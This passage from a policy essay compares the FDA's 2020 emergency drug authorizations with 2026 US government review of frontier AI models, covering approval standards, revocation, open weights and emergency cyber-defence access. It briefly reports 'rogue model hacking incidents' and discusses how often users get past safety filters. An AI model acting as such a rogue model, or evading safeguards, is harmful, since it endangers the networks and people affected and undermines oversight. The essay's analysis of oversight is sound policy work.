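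The events of June gave approval regulation new supporters. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the executive order laid out the basis for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Anthropic objected to the withdrawal but wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto.

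*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building free speech protections into any licensing of weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. When American courts allow the government to license speech at all, they usually require clear criteria, a prompt decision and quick access to a judge.

Most of these safeguards protect companies and users from a government that blocks too much. They would do less against a government that approves too much, which was the problem with hydroxychloroquine. A company has a strong reason to sue if the regulator rejects its model, but not if the regulator approves it too hastily. The people put at risk by a hasty approval may not know they are at risk, or may be unable to show a judge that the decision injured them. A statute meant to prevent a repeat of 2020 would therefore also need to require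 the regulator to publish its reasons for approving a model.

Critics object to giving the government this power at all. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power". It would prefer that companies voluntarily give CAISI a few weeks with any model that has substantially new capabilities, which requires no new law. The 2020 cases support the institute's warning, but the June withdrawal weakens the case for its alternative. The withdrawal showed that a choke point can appear without a licensing statute, in which case fewer rules limit how officials use it.

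### The EUA comparison, feature by feature

The table compares emergency drug authorization in 2020 with American AI review in 2026. The analogy is an inference from the FDA's record, and some rows support it much better than others.

| Feature | The FDA in 2020 | US review of frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | Legally required before any EUA | Not needed to tighten or relax review |
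| Lower standard | "May be effective", set out in a statute | No published standard to lower |
| Government sponsor | BARDA and HHS requested the two treatment EUAs | No formal request, but agencies want the models for cyber defence |
| Pressure on officials | The White House pressed an agency with its own legal duties | White House offices take part in the review |
| Use beyond the conditions | Officials ordered hydroxychloroquine sent to pharmacies | Users get around safeguards; the company can detect some of it |
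| Evidence gathered afterwards | Sparse reports, no comparison group | Detailed usage records, no comparison group |
| Revocation | After 79 days for hydroxychloroquine, five years for plasma | Within hours for a hosted model; impossible for downloaded weights |

The comparison is weakest on the EUA's lower standard of evidence, which relaxes the proof that a product works. The FDA knew a good deal about hydroxychloroquine's side effects and almost nothing about its benefit against COVID-19. AI is closer to the reverse, since programmers can tell within days whether a new model helps them, while its dangers may take months to appear. An emergency rule for AI would therefore have to relax the proof of safety. Almost any model would pass a test that required only a reasonable belief that it "may be safe".

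The two cases also differ in who consents to the risk. A hospital patient who accepted plasma took most of the risk personally. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients there never agreed to that risk. In this respect, releasing a model to the general public is more like a vaccine campaign than a hospital treatment, which is a reason to hold it to a stricter standard, as the FDA did with vaccines.

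The government's interest as a user is a closer match to the FDA case. The June order directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. It also makes CISA one of the bodies that design the review. A CISA official could one day have to urge hospitals to adopt a model and also help decide whether it needs further review. FDA staff had a similar dual role when they helped write the hydroxychloroquine request that their agency then granted.

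Political pressure would meet less resistance than it did at the FDA, whose career scientists had legal duties, a public advisory committee and a reputation built over decades. CAISI has technical staff, but the order gives it no role. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that officials had told CAISI to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked on the order. CAISI also belongs to the department that issued the June export controls. It still tested Fable and GPT-5.6, so the government clearly values its work, but the government has no obligation to wait for the results.

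Conditions on use would probably be easier to enforce for a hosted model than they were for hydroxychloroquine tablets. The federal government lost track of the tablets once they left its stockpile, whereas an AI company can record every request and close an account. But the company can enforce a condition only if it can observe what the condition depends on. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, and a rule that limits a model to "defensive" work is even harder to enforce, because the search for a flaw begins the same way whether the user intends to fix it or exploit it.

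### What could take the place of a randomized trial

The RECOVERY trial eventually produced a number on hydroxychloroquine that officials could not easily dispute. AI reviewers have several kinds of evidence, but none answers the whole question of whether a model is safe to release as directly.

Ability tests, such as OpenAI's work on the two browsers, are roughly like laboratory experiments on cells. They show what a model did under set conditions. A failure is weaker evidence about the model's abilities than a success, because a more skilled tester or better tools might have enabled the model to succeed.

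Anthropic's reply to the Amazon report used a better design, giving the same task to weaker models for comparison. If they do equally well, the new model has added nothing to the danger from that task. Anthropic has proposed scoring every method of bypassing safeguards partly on this basis, by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the method works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find out about it. The comparison does not cover tasks that nobody thought to try.

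Researchers can also run randomized trials with people. In a hypothetical trial, they could give 200 volunteers a week to break into a test network and have a computer randomly choose 100 of them to use the new model. If 30 succeed with the model and 10 without it, the model raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. This measures how much the model helps volunteers with one task in one week, but a regulator also needs to know how many criminals would try and what they would do with months to practise.

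A lottery for early access could be used to measure a model's benefits, as a lottery for scarce plasma could have been used to measure the plasma's. If 40 hospital groups want to use a new model to find flaws in their software and the developer can support only 20 at first, drawing lots would create two comparable groups at no extra cost. Officials chose about 20 companies for the GPT-5.6 preview. Had they chosen them at random from a longer list, they might have learned how much the model helps defenders.

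None of these methods can measure the risk of rare disasters. By the same arithmetic as for rare vaccine reactions, testers would need about 300 million conversations without a disaster to be confident that the rate was below one in 100 million, far more than any test before release includes. Even a sample that large would be misleading if it came from ordinary users, because attackers search for the unusual request that works and then repeat it.

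The percentage of requests a filter blocks does not translate directly into the percentage of attacks it prevents. The filter that returned Fable to the market blocks 99 percent of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That figure is only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent. The company can also suspend an account that keeps trying, and Anthropic said that what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker.

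### Whether a release can be undone

A company that hosts its model runs it on computers the company controls, and users reach it over the internet, so the company can withdraw it completely. On the day it received the order, Anthropic announced that it was disabling Fable and Mythos for all its customers. The FDA could not have done the same with hydroxychloroquine tablets that pharmacies and patients already had.

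Switching off a model does not undo what people have already done with it. A criminal keeps any attack code the model wrote. A rival developer that has collected millions of answers can still train its own model on them. If someone has stolen the weights, the company can switch off only its own copy.

Withdrawing a model can also be harmful once people depend on it. Anthropic complained in June that, three days after launch, the government was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. After a year, hospitals might rely on such a model to monitor their networks, and turning it off without a replacement could be dangerous. Officials would then have a genuine reason to leave the model running despite doubts about its safety, and the company would also have a commercial interest in keeping it available.

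With downloadable weights, however, anyone who has a copy can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still help only if the government applies them at the right points in the supply chain. The government could punish later misuse or ask websites to remove the files, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

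A fast route with weak evidence is therefore much easier to defend for a hosted model, where a mistake might last for days, than for an open model, where publishing the weights makes the mistake permanent. The August framework is instead more lenient toward open models. According to Axios, it leaves them out entirely and specifies that nothing in it should restrict them after release.

The exclusion has a legal explanation as well as a political one. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government few ways to regulate open-weight models. There is also a practical argument for exempting older or weaker open models, since reviewing them would take up developers' time and reveal little new danger. Whatever the reason for the exclusion, the release of a highly capable open model is still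 hard to reverse.

### A model needed during an attack

The best argument for a fast route is that a new model might stop an attack already under way. Suppose criminals are using AI to break into 40 hospitals a week through a flaw that nobody can locate, and a company has a new model that could probably find and repair the flaw in two days. During a full 30-day review, the criminals would break into about 170 hospitals. Some of the reviewers' remaining questions, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, have little to do with letting a few dozen security engineers use it.

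OpenAI made a similar argument about the June preview, objecting that this kind of government access process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The government has already used something like a fast route. On 26 June, it allowed a set of US organizations to resume using Mythos 5 for defence, four days before it lifted the controls on the public version.

The best argument against an emergency release is that criminals could use the model to find the same flaw it finds for the hospitals, and a hurried review is more likely to miss a way around its safeguards. The benefit is also less certain than it looks. Officials in March 2020 thought they had a drug that would help, and the hospitals in the example might need weeks to install a repair even if the model wrote one overnight. Models can also cause damage on their own. The Center for American Progress refers to numerous recently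 disclosed "rogue model hacking incidents", and an emergency programme would give a barely tested model access to hospital networks when staff had the least time to supervise it.

An attack would also help everyone who wanted the model released for other reasons, including the company, which would like to sell it, and political leaders, who would like to announce that they had acted. Once officials had called the model safe enough for hospitals, they would find it awkward to explain why banks and schools could not have it too. Temporary access could then spread as it did in the plasma programme.

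The argument for speed is strong when a small number of named defenders would use a hosted model that the company monitors and can switch off. It hardly supports a general release, because the hospitals can use the model without the public having it, and it supports publishing the weights even less. Anyone who requests an exception for the hospitals should therefore have to show why restricted access would not be enough.
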